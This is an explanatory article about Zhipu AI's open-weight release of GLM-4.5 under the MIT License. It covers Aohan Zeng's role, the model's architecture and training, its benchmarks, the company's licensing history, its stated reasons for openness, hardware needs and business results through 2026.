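# Aohan Zeng, Zhipu AI and the open release of GLM-4.5

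## What Zhipu released in July 2025 and on what terms

The Beijing company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released the large language model GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025 under the MIT License. The licence allows anyone to download the model, run it on their own machines, modify it and sell the result. Zhipu released a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, on the same day and terms. Aohan Zeng, a researcher who came to Zhipu from Tsinghua University, was one of the four people who led the technical work.

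Users can download GLM-4.5's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A model's size is its number of parameters, another name for weights. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run it, whether or not its maker also publishes the training data and code. With hosted access, the model stays on a company's servers and users send it requests, so the company can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it. Zhipu also sells hosted access to GLM-4.5, but users can run the model themselves instead.

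Zhipu built GLM-4.5 as an agentic model, meaning one trained to carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor.

### Zhipu and Aohan Zeng

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, the computer science laboratory behind the academic search platform AMiner. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing met in that group and founded the company in June 2019. Other accounts name Li Juanzi, also of Tsinghua, as Tang's co-founder. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later. The company began using its new English name shortly before GLM-4.5, and its April 2025 press release *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance*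 (2025) refers to "Z.ai (formerly Zhipu)".

Zeng's own role has to be worked out from author lists, which need careful reading. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, built to match OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Zeng and Xiao Liu were joint lead authors and did part of the work as interns at Zhipu. An appendix names them as "Student Leaders" and Tang as project leader. It lists Zeng under the model's code and architecture, training stability, monitoring of the two-month run and much of the testing. Liu, Tang and Yuxiao Dong wrote the main text, and Zeng helped write the appendix.

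He is also listed first on *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a history of the company's models up to GLM-4, but that list is alphabetical by first name, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. The technical report on the 2025 model, *GLM-4.5* (2025), is better evidence of his role because it lists "Tech Leads" separately, with Zeng first of four. In the report on its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), he is first of seven.

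None of these lists credits Zeng, or anyone else, with choosing a licence. An account named "Sengxian" uploaded the chat model ChatGLM-6B and its licence file in March 2023, according to the file history on the Tsinghua group's publishing account (THUDM, 2023), and a Hugging Face profile identifies Sengxian as Zeng. So he posted the terms, but it is unknown whether he had any say in them.

### How the model works and how Zhipu trained it

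GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, of which it uses only 32 billion for each token (a word or a piece of one). Most of its layers contain 160 small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks eight of them, which work alongside one more that is always on. GLM-4.5 therefore needs roughly as much computation per token as a model a tenth of its size. GLM-4.5-Air has the same design, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Two other Chinese open models of the time were larger, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K2 with just over a trillion. Zeng's team gave GLM-4.5 fewer experts and more layers than either, because they had found that deeper models reasoned better.

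The training text came to 23 trillion tokens. In *GLM-4.5*, a blog post from the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's breakdown of 15 trillion tokens of general text followed by 7 trillion of code and reasoning. The rest came from later, smaller stages, in which the team trained the model on whole code repositories, machine-written solutions to hard problems, long documents and synthetic records of agents at work. During these stages, the team also increased the longest passage the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to about 131,000.

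In the next phase, the team built separate, complete models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. It called these expert models too, though "expert" has a different meaning here. The team trained each model first on a small set of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. On agent tasks, the model tried each problem *x* several times, and attempt *y* earned credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of the whole batch, *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*), so an attempt counted only to the extent that it did better or worse than the others. For web searches, the reward was for a correct final answer. For coding, it depended mainly on passing the tests attached to a real software problem. A badly formed call to a tool ended the attempt with a reward of zero.

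When an agent model stopped improving, the team had it write new worked examples, trained a new starting model on them, and began again with harder tasks. The last step was distillation, which means training one model on the output of others. The expert models produced millions of answers, and the team filtered out the wrong and broken ones and trained the base model on the rest. Some of those answers contained long reasoning and some contained none, so the finished model has two modes, one that works through a problem before answering and one that replies at once.

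### The scores of July 2025

Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on 12 benchmarks. The three most relevant to agentic work are TAU-Bench, which simulates customer service in a shop and at an airline; SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software problems to fix; and BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. The TAU-Bench figures below are averages of the shop and airline scores.

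| Model | TAU-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 70.1% | 64.2% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3% | 70.4% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.5% | 67.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.2% | 69.1% | 49.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 62.6% | 65.4% | 7.9% |

Averaged over all 12, GLM-4.5 came third, behind o3 and xAI's Grok 4 and just ahead of Claude Opus 4. Air came sixth.

GLM-4.5 placed third on average, but its rank varied from task to task. On web browsing it beat both Claude models but was far behind o3. The *GLM-4.5* report describes o4-mini, at 28.3%, as second best on that task, but its own results put Grok 4 at 32.6%, which leaves GLM-4.5 fourth. On software repair it trailed Kimi K2, another open model, by about a point. Zhipu chose the benchmarks and ran the tests itself, using its own version of the simulated customer in TAU-Bench. On release day Willison had seen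 no independent results, and he noticed that the comparison included no model from Meta or Mistral, the best-known Western makers of open-weight models.

A smaller test may be more telling. Human testers worked through 52 programming tasks with GLM-4.5 and its rivals inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Against Claude Sonnet 4, GLM-4.5 won 40.4% of the tasks, tied 9.6% and lost 50%. It won 53.9% against Kimi K2 and 80.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Zhipu published the records of these runs, so outsiders can at least check the judging.

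Zhipu reported one safety benchmark for GLM-4.5, SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 89.9%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A high score shows that a model can pick the safe answer from a list, which is quite different from refusing a harmful request in the middle of a task.

All these numbers are now out of date. By February 2026 Zhipu was comparing *GLM-5*, which has 744 billion parameters, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models have since overtaken those too.

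### The MIT License and what came before it

The MIT License lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work. The only condition is that copies or substantial portions of the work keep the copyright notice and licence text. Users need not register, publish their changes or notify Zhipu. The work comes with no warranty.

There are two things a developer cannot do with such a licence. It has no restrictions on use, so someone who turns GLM-4.5 to fraud may be breaking the law but is not breaking the licence. Nor does it offer any means of recall. Zhipu could delete its download pages tomorrow and every existing copy would go on working, on the old terms. (For GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company wrote a licence with an extra condition for very large hosting firms.)

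Zhipu's earlier licences were stricter. *The GLM-130B License*, which covered the 2022 model, was revocable, allowed only non-commercial research, and prohibited military use and anything that might undermine China's national security and unity. The ban on commercial use was hard to reconcile with the GLM-130B paper, in which Zeng and colleagues had recommended the model to small companies as a way to avoid paying for hosted access. Terms for ChatGLM-6B loosened within months of its release, and a later model card from THUDM offers free commercial use to anyone who fills in a questionnaire. *The glm-4-9b License*, which covered the GLM-4-9B model released in June 2024, was also revocable. It required businesses to register and display the words "Built with glm-4", and anyone who used the model to improve another had to begin the new model's name with "glm-4".

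Zhipu changed its licensing terms in the spring of 2025, three months before GLM-4.5. *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025) dates the new models to 14 April in its release notes, and the company's press release put all of them, at 9 and 32 billion parameters, under the MIT License. GLM-4.5 kept this licence, but it was Zhipu's leading model and eleven times the size of the largest April model. In 2023 and 2024 Zhipu had usually kept its biggest chat models on its own servers and released small ones for download. According to the history by Zeng and colleagues, ChatGLM-130B went live on a website the day ChatGLM-6B became downloadable, and Zhipu later sold hosted access to GLM-4 while offering GLM-4-9B as a free download.

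Other Chinese developers had already chosen similar terms. DeepSeek had used the MIT License for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and for an updated V3 in March. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a longer licence that is nearly as permissive. It adds an explicit grant of patent rights, which lapses for a user who sues over patents in the licensed work, and it requires people to mark the files they have changed. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT text with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Very few users would notice these differences. The licences gave a firm choosing between GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 that summer no reason to prefer either model.

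### Why "open source" is a disputed label

Zhipu calls GLM-4.5 open source, while Willison called it an "open weight" release. Which term fits depends on what Zhipu published. According to the model card for *GLM-4.5*, the downloads include the base models from before the final training phase, the finished models, and compressed versions of the finished models, each in both sizes. The code for running them is also public, as are the company's evaluation toolkit and slime, the software it used for reinforcement learning.

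Zhipu did not release the training data. The technical report lists the types of data used (webpages, social media, books, papers and code repositories) and explains how the team filtered them, but outsiders could not assemble the same 23 trillion tokens from that description. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Some critics consider even that too weak and want the data. GLM-4.5 is open source in the looser, everyday sense that people can download the model and do as they like with it.

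Zhipu had disclosed more about how it trained GLM-130B in 2022, releasing the training logs and naming the main collections of text it had used, with their sizes. However, it allowed outsiders to do less with that model than with GLM-4.5.

### Who could run it

Anyone with permission to run GLM-4.5 still needs a machine that can hold its weights. At 16 bits per parameter, its 355 billion parameters take up 710 GB (355 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). Storing each parameter in fewer bits, called quantization, reduces the total with some loss of accuracy.

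| Bits per parameter | GLM-4.5 (355 billion) | GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 710 GB | 212 GB |
| 8 | 355 GB | 106 GB |
| 4 | 178 GB | 53 GB |

The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory needed. Each token uses only 32 billion parameters, but the next may need different ones, so all 355 billion have to be loaded. The table's figures are minimums because they leave out the working memory that a conversation takes up and a few components that the official parameter count omits. vLLM's *GLM-4.5*, a guide to running the model with that popular serving program, puts the total at about 358 billion parameters.

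Zhipu said the large model needed at least sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run at 16-bit precision, or eight at 8-bit precision, and twice as many for the longest inputs. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and eight of them fill a standard data-centre server. A company, a university or a cloud customer renting by the hour could therefore run GLM-4.5, but almost nobody could run it at home.

At 8 bits, Air needed only two H100s. Willison reported that a developer, Ivan Fioravanti, had it running at 4 bits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The cheapest such desktop then cost about $3,500. Fioravanti later reduced the model to 3 bits, and Willison ran that version on his own laptop, where it took up 48 GB.

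Altering the models takes more hardware than running them. On the *GLM-4.5* model card, Zhipu lists sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for altering the large model with LoRA, and four for Air. LoRA is a light form of retraining that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Retraining every weight in the large model took 128 Nvidia H20 chips.

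## The reasons Zeng and Zhipu give for open weights

Zeng has published very little under his own name about why Zhipu releases its models openly. He may have been among the Zhipu staff who answered questions on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA in August 2025, but no remark on openness from that session is confirmed as his. His Hugging Face profile doesn't give any reasons either.

Most of the case for openness therefore comes from other people, mainly Zixuan Li, who runs Zhipu's overseas products, and Tang Jie. The exception is a 2022 argument that Zeng helped write.

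### The 2022 argument

The GLM-130B project began with a brainstorming meeting at Tsinghua in December 2021. According to Zeng and colleagues, most people in the world could not use GPT-3, and it supported only English. The group wanted a bilingual model that anyone could download and run on a single server. They chose 130 billion parameters because that was the most that would fit on a server with eight 40 GB Nvidia chips. At first they could not find an organisation willing to pay for such a large project and then give the result away. In April 2022, Zhipu agreed to supply the computing power.

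In the paper's ethics statement, the team conceded that people could use such a model for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and harassment. Zeng and his co-authors argued that wider access is a better defence than the restrictions some people favour. Only governments and large corporations can afford to train models of this size, they wrote, and nothing guarantees that these organisations will do no harm with them. People without access to such a model cannot even recognise the part it plays in the harm. Publishing one lets any researcher work on countermeasures, such as software that detects machine-written text.

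Nearly the same passage appears in the appendix that Zeng helped write, and it is the closest thing to a statement of his own views.

The strength of the argument depends on who is likely to misuse the model. Governments and large corporations already have models, so publishing another adds little to what they can do and benefits everyone else considerably. But a fraudster who could never afford to train a model gains one through publication. In the ethics statement, the team's only real response to this risk is that it did not anticipate hazardous outputs. The team also worked hard to make GLM-130B cheap to run, compressing it until it fitted on four gaming graphics cards, which helps fraudsters as much as poor universities. In 2022 this weakness in the argument was tolerable, since GLM-130B wrote text about as well as GPT-3 and did little else. GLM-4.5 can operate a browser and a terminal,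 so the 2022 argument cannot be applied to it unchanged.

The other half of the 2022 argument has held up better. Researchers with hosted access see only what a model writes, but with the weights they can examine its internal states as it processes an input, look for the source of a bias or falsehood, and alter the weights to test a repair. This is true of any model, however capable.

The appendix adds some practical benefits. A small company could train the model further on its own customer-service records, or use it to produce a smaller and cheaper one. The appendix also gives an environmental reason. Training GLM-130B consumed 442 megawatt-hours of electricity and released 257 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the team hoped that publishing the model would spare others from repeating the work. That saving depends on developers using the published model instead of training new ones, and Zhipu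 itself has since trained several successors.

Three years later, the abstract of *GLM-4.5* says the release is meant "to advance research in reasoning and agentic AI systems". The introduction adds that no single open model had yet excelled at reasoning, coding and agentic work together, and that Zhipu published its evaluation toolkit so that others could reproduce the scores. A research purpose explains why Zhipu would publish the weights but not why it lets anyone sell them, since the research-only licence of 2022 would have served that purpose just as well.

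### Recognition first, income later

Li has said much more about the business reasons. He studied AI safety at MIT, joined Zhipu in 2024 and by 2025 was its director of product and generative AI strategy. His fullest account is in ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* (2025), a podcast episode transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*.

One of the hosts asked Li why so many Chinese developers had released open weights. Li first cited research, which he called the top priority, then spent far longer on the market. He said that American companies will not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, but will use a Chinese model through an American hosting firm such as Fireworks or on their own chips, and that both require the weights. Another host, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American non-profit laboratory Ai2, said this matched his own experience. He could not sign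 up for Zhipu's hosted service at work, but he used the output of several Chinese models to train his own.

Li had told the physicist Steve Hsu much the same in August 2025, on Hsu's podcast Manifold. In 2024 about half of Zhipu's models were proprietary, so the company could not work with American hosting firms or the organisations that run benchmarks. Zhipu changed its thinking because of DeepSeek's R1, when it saw that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from hosted access to it. Li compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a bite.

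The dates fit his account, since Zhipu adopted the MIT License about three months after R1 came out. They also suggest that Zhipu opened its best models because a competitor had shown that doing so could be worthwhile.

Zhipu now treats American attention as a way of winning customers in China. According to Li, the Chinese technology press follows what American engineers and executives post online, and Chinese companies judge a model partly by its reputation abroad. Zhipu used to ignore this and sell directly to Chinese enterprises. Li thought ByteDance's models were underrated abroad only because they were closed. Zhipu had little other publicity. In August 2025 it had about 13,000 followers on X, and a post that Li did not promote would get around a thousand views.

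This also helps explain how fast Zhipu publishes. Li said the company releases the weights within hours of finishing training, after a round of evaluation. He would have liked a week to prepare hosting firms and the makers of coding tools, but the company treats the open release as the priority. Releasing this quickly also gives outsiders no time to test a model before it can no longer be recalled.

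Li was open about the cost of publishing. He told Hsu that Zhipu got perhaps 5% or 10% of all the services built on GLM models, and that it earned nothing when customers used an American host. If a company keeps a share *s* of the use of its model, and prices stay the same, it gains only when total use is more than 1/*s* times what the closed model would have attracted. That is ten times the use at 10%, and twenty times at 5%. Competition between hosts raises the multiple needed by pushing prices down, while fame lowers it by helping the company sell other things.

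In AI Proem's *Z.ai/ Zhipu*, a December 2025 interview with Grace Shao, Li accepted that the plan depends on this. He said 5% is enough if GLM becomes really famous, but "totally not okay" if it doesn't. Customers often ask him what they would be paying for when they could run the same model themselves. He answers that they would get faster output, built-in search and, above all, the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. He found that subscribers tend to stay, while people who pay by the token switch models from one day to the next.

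Li gave Hsu a further reason: Chinese laboratories need more efficient methods because chips are scarce, and they learn these methods from one another. Both GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 owed a lot to the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Learning from one another is a good reason to publish technical reports but a weaker reason to publish weights, because a rival can copy a design from a paper.

Li's job is to find partners and sell subscriptions, so the commercial slant of his account is unsurprising. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, introduced the interview by calling Chinese open weights a practical marketing tactic more than an ideological commitment, and Li's account mostly supports that view.

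### Access as a principle

Zhipu's public language became much grander in June 2026, when it launched GLM-5.2 just after a US directive had cut off access to some American models. In a statement issued with the launch, Zhipu called the restriction "deeply regrettable" and declared that science should be global. It said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, should be a foundation for all humanity, not a privilege that a few people control and can revoke at any moment. The company described its own response as "radical openness". An English text of the statement is on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where one reader connected it to the trouble over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

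The text has no named author, but Tang Jie reused its wording in a letter that July, so he at least endorsed it. He has also argued that many independent reviewers find flaws faster.

Programmers have long made that argument for open-source software, where anyone can read the code, spot a mistake and send in a correction. It applies only partly to language models. Outsiders can probe a published model more thoroughly than a company's own staff could, but nobody can read 355 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code, and fixing a flaw does not repair the copies people have already downloaded. Tang's version of the argument is about faults in the model itself, whereas the version in the GLM-130B paper is about what powerful organisations might do with a model.

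The argument about revocation is harder to dismiss. Access to a hosted model depends on the host's government as well as on the host. A business that built its software on one of the restricted models could lose access overnight through no fault of its own, a risk it would not face if it had its own copy of a model's weights.

Zhipu claimed in the same statement that it had "always believed" in this, yet as late as 2024 it kept its flagship model closed and its licences revocable. The launch was also less radical than the statement's language. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to Coding Plan subscribers that night, promised wider hosted access for the following week, and gave no date for releasing the weights. Although the statement was about all humanity, it also called the model the company's main engine for building the "strongest domestic coding model", which is a national goal.

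By the end of the month the model was open, and Li was defending the decision in more practical terms. In *GLM-5.2*, a talk by video link to a conference of AI engineers in San Francisco, Li (2026) said people always ask him whether Zhipu minds losing business to other hosting firms. He replied that openness serves both sides, because users want security and control and Zhipu wants their trust. A company or a government, "especially in the Western world", can download the model and run it on its own premises. Li had told ChinaTalk that Americans will not use a Chinese service, and here he presented that same obstacle as a benefit to the customer.

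Chinese President Xi Jinping used similar language at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Scientific American reported that he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Zhipu had adopted its policy more than a year earlier, so the resemblance does not show that Beijing set it. Li also told Hsu in 2025 that the pursuit of general intelligence was "a human thing" and not a contest between the United States and China.

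Between 2022 and 2026, the emphasis moved from researchers who could not study large models to customers and countries that feared losing access to them. The speakers' jobs explain some of that change, since academics writing for a conference talk about research and a head of product talks about customers. The GLM-130B paper already had a passage on saving small companies money, and Li still put research first when ChinaTalk asked him. But the 2022 paper contains nothing like the later worry about governments cutting people off.

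### How much openness each reason requires

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download under various licences. Most of the reasons Zhipu gives would also justify a less open release than one under the MIT License.

| Reason | Least openness that would satisfy it |
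|---|---|
| Checking benchmark scores | Hosted access to a version that does not change |
| Studying internal states and testing repairs | Weights for vetted researchers |
| Letting anyone recognise and counter misuse | Weights that anyone may download, for research only |
| Fame among developers | Weights that anyone may download |
| Sale through American hosting firms | Public weights with a licence for commercial hosting |
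| Use on a customer's own premises | Weights under a private contract |
| Protection against being cut off | Weights under a licence that nobody can revoke |

In principle, giving vetted researchers access to a model meets most of the research case for open weights, but Zeng's team had some reason to distrust this approach. When they compared GLM-130B with OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size that Meta shared with approved researchers, they had to copy the scores from Meta's own paper. Zeng and colleagues explain in a footnote that applications for access had gone months without approval, but they do not say why. Access under such a scheme depends on the people who run it, and a laboratory in Beijing could reasonably expect to wait longer than one in Boston.

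A company does not seem to need a permissive licence to become famous. Li told Manifold that Zhipu became very famous in 2023 for GLM-130B and ChatGLM-6B. GLM-130B was restricted to non-commercial research.

Hosting firms need the right to sell access to a model. One commenter on Hacker News liked GLM because he could choose an American host that kept none of his data. But a company can attach conditions to that right, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. Within weeks of K2's release, Willison (2025) noted that the larger Chinese models, including K2, were increasingly available from other providers. The MIT License mostly adds convenience, since a customer's lawyers can read it in a minute and find nothing to negotiate. In exchange, Zhipu loses track of how its model is used, and Li told Hsu that the company cannot trace the services that other firms run on it.

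Customers who want to run the model on their own premises could in principle do so without public weights, because Zhipu supplies private installations. Li told AI Proem that China's large state-owned enterprises prefer these. But a Western government would probably hesitate to sign such a contract with a company on the US export blacklist, and public weights let it run the model without a contract.

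Protection against being cut off is the only reason on the list that requires Zhipu to give up the power to withdraw the model. Zhipu gives up that power under the MIT License, but kept it in its own licences up to 2024. People who download the model to do harm are also protected from being cut off.

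## Whether openness won users against DeepSeek and Qwen

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on the premises of Chinese companies and public bodies. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a thirtieth of the price, and anyone could install it. In an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by KrASIA, a Zhipu employee described taking five or six customer calls a day over the New Year holiday, mostly from people asking whether Zhipu could set up DeepSeek for them. Another employee estimated that nearly 30% of customers switched, and said Zhipu kept some others with steep discounts. Both employees are unnamed, so the 30% figure is a rough guide at best.

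After that, Zhipu could hardly keep its best model closed. Customers will pay for a closed model only if it is clearly better than the free ones or comes with something else they want. ByteDance had a large audience, with 97 million monthly users on its Doubao app in March 2025, against 10 million for Zhipu's ChatGLM. Alibaba had a cloud business and could give a model away while renting out the computers to run it. Zhipu had neither, and DeepSeek was taking customers from its only business.

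At an emergency meeting in May 2025, Zhipu's executives decided to replace its separate models for text, code and other uses with one large model for reasoning, coding and agentic work, over the objections of shareholders who thought it too expensive. That model became GLM-4.5. Zhipu had adopted the MIT License only a month before the meeting, so it is hard to separate the effect of the licence from that of the better model.

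### The competition in July 2025

Earlier in the month that GLM-4.5 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released four open Qwen models in a single week, by the count of VentureBeat (2025). *GLM-4.5, an Open, Agentic Contender*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, remarked that the best open model for agentic work was changing weekly. Because so many competing models also had permissive licences, Zhipu needed another way to stand out.

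Zhipu chose to compete on size and coding. GLM-4.5 has half as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and a third as many as Kimi K2. That saves memory but not much computation, since GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion. Alibaba's main Qwen3 model was smaller, at 235 billion parameters, and Zhipu estimated that it was slightly better at reasoning, with an average score of 69.4 to GLM-4.5's 67.7.

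For coding, Zhipu relied on its 52-task comparison, in which GLM-4.5 beat Qwen3-Coder on 42 tasks (80.8%) and Kimi K2 on 28 (53.9%).

| Opponent | GLM-4.5 won | Tied | GLM-4.5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 42 | 4 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 28 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The result against Qwen3-Coder is far too lopsided to be luck. The one against Kimi K2 is less secure. If each decided task were a coin toss, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in fifteen. Zhipu also designed the tasks and ran the test. Its testers worked with each model over several rounds and adjusted their instructions as they went, so their habits could have affected the score.

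### What GLM-4.5 cost to use

Zhipu charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.20 per million output tokens for hosted access to GLM-4.5. CNBC reported $0.11 and $0.28. VentureBeat found these lower prices in a Chinese price chart, where they seemed to cover only requests with up to 32,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. The international price for cached input, text the server has kept from an earlier request, was also $0.11.

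At standard prices, a coding job with 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $0.60 + 0.2 × $2.20 = $1.04 on GLM-4.5. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so the same job cost $3 + 0.2 × $15 = $6. That is nearly six times as much, provided GLM-4.5 needed no more tokens or attempts to finish. (KrASIA's figure of one-seventh matches only the output price.) A user would have had to split the job into at least a thousand requests to get the prices CNBC reported.

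Against DeepSeek, Zhipu had no such advantage. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, which made the same job $0.99.

### Signs that openness paid

Downloads are a poor measure of an open model's success, because a cloud company can download the weights once and serve a million people, while one developer's test script may download them every night.

Use through other hosts is more informative. *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026), an account of Zhipu's September 2026 call with analysts, reports that the company could handle only about 10% of the requests for GLM-5.2 after the model's release that June. Most of the rest went to other firms running the open weights. The figure must be an estimate, since Zhipu cannot trace what other hosts do, but it is close to the 5% or 10% that Zixuan Li had given a year earlier.

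Zhipu kept only a tenth of the use of GLM-5.2, but it had run out of computing power and would have had to turn most of the other customers away if the model had been closed. The open weights kept them on a Zhipu model, though other companies got the money. The best outside evidence that Zhipu gained on DeepSeek comes from Vercel, an American hosting platform, which found that use of GLM-5.2 grew faster than that of any other model released in 2026, including DeepSeek V4.

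The coding subscriptions are harder to interpret. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports that the GLM Coding Plan had more than 242,000 paying developers. That was Zhipu's registered English name until July 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd., according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026). Zhipu raised the subscription price by 30% in February 2026 and still had to limit new subscriptions to 500 a day. Sales rose more than fifteenfold when it fully reopened them that summer. Subscribers use Zhipu's servers and never need the weights, so the licence can only have helped indirectly, by making the model known.

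Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised about HK$5 billion. Its shares rose from an issue price of HK$116.2 to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June (AIX财经, *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己*, 2026). According to 吕's *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (2026), they had fallen to HK$720 by 16 September, still about six times the issue price.

Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, reported that Zhipu's shares rose as much as 48% on Monday 15 June, after the company said it would publish the model's weights that week. Investors were also reacting to two other events. Zhipu had launched the model on the Saturday, and on the Friday Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 to comply with a US directive blocking foreign users. The rise therefore can't be attributed to openness alone.

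American programmers liked the model itself. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who used it all day and called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver".

### Losses, running costs and rival hosts

Zhipu's accounts show a much less favorable picture. The 2026 column below comes from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

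| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 954 |
| of which hosted access | 48 | 190 | 825 |
| of which installed on customers' premises | 264 | 534 | 129 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted net loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 1,964 |
| Gross margin | 56.3% | 41.0% | 26.4% |

In 2025 Zhipu lost six and a half times its revenue. The adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay, listing costs and an accounting charge on investors' pre-listing stakes, was more than four times revenue in 2025 and about twice revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of the spending was on research, which a closed company would also have to pay for, so the losses alone aren't evidence against openness. But Zhipu must earn much more from its models to cover them, and every customer who uses another host makes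 that harder.

Hosted access is also expensive to provide. Providing it used about 75 of every 100 yuan that customers paid for it in the first half of 2026. Zhipu says it has cut its running cost per token by 80% and roughly doubled its average price since the start of the year. If both changes had applied for the whole half-year, the margin on hosted access would have been far above the 24.6% that Zhipu reported, so much of the improvement probably came late or covered only part of its traffic.

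Other companies were also selling GLM-5.2, and a Zhipu employee told 36Kr that Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Kingsoft Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine were all promoting it heavily. Zhipu later signed revenue-sharing agreements with several large cloud companies and expected the first income from them in October 2026. 李 connects these agreements to the licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosting firms to get Zhipu's permission. Hosts did not need permission under the MIT License.

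Zhipu's revenue from installing models for customers grew at first, even though GLM-4.5's weights were free. Subtracting first-half revenue from the full-year figure gives about RMB 372 million for the second half of 2025, when GLM-4.5 came out, more than double the RMB 162 million of the first half. This revenue then dropped sharply in 2026. Zhipu attributes the drop to choosing its projects more carefully and to customers moving to hosted access. Free weights may have contributed, but the strong second half of 2025 makes it unlikely that they were the main cause.

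Zhipu's most impressive recent figure, a reported $1.6 billion in annualised revenue from hosted access in August 2026, needs some care because it is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. As 贾 (2026) points out in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*, the measure comes from subscription software, where long contracts make next year's income fairly predictable. Zhipu recognised 89.6% of its half-year revenue at a point in time, mostly as customers used the models, and those customers can stop whenever they like. In September the company reported $1.8 billion across all its businesses and raised its year-end target from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Its actual first-half revenue was about 30% below a Bloomberg forecast, according to 魏 (2026) in *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*.

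For now, investors are covering the difference. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that Z.ai raised about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds.

### What the laboratories take from one another

Openness also lets Zhipu use its rivals' research. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention for GLM-5, released in February 2026. A language model's attention mechanism normally compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek added a small component that quickly scores the earlier tokens and selects the relevant ones, so that the model runs full attention only on those. The paper *GLM-5* reports that this cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

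Zhipu had tried other ways to reduce this work on a 9-billion-parameter model, and all of them made the model less accurate at finding details in long texts. DeepSeek's method did better, and it could be added to a mostly trained model. Zhipu first trained the new component for 1,000 steps, then trained the model with it on 20 billion tokens, about 2% of the 943.7 billion DeepSeek had used. The resulting model roughly matched the original on long-text tests, scoring higher on some and lower on others.

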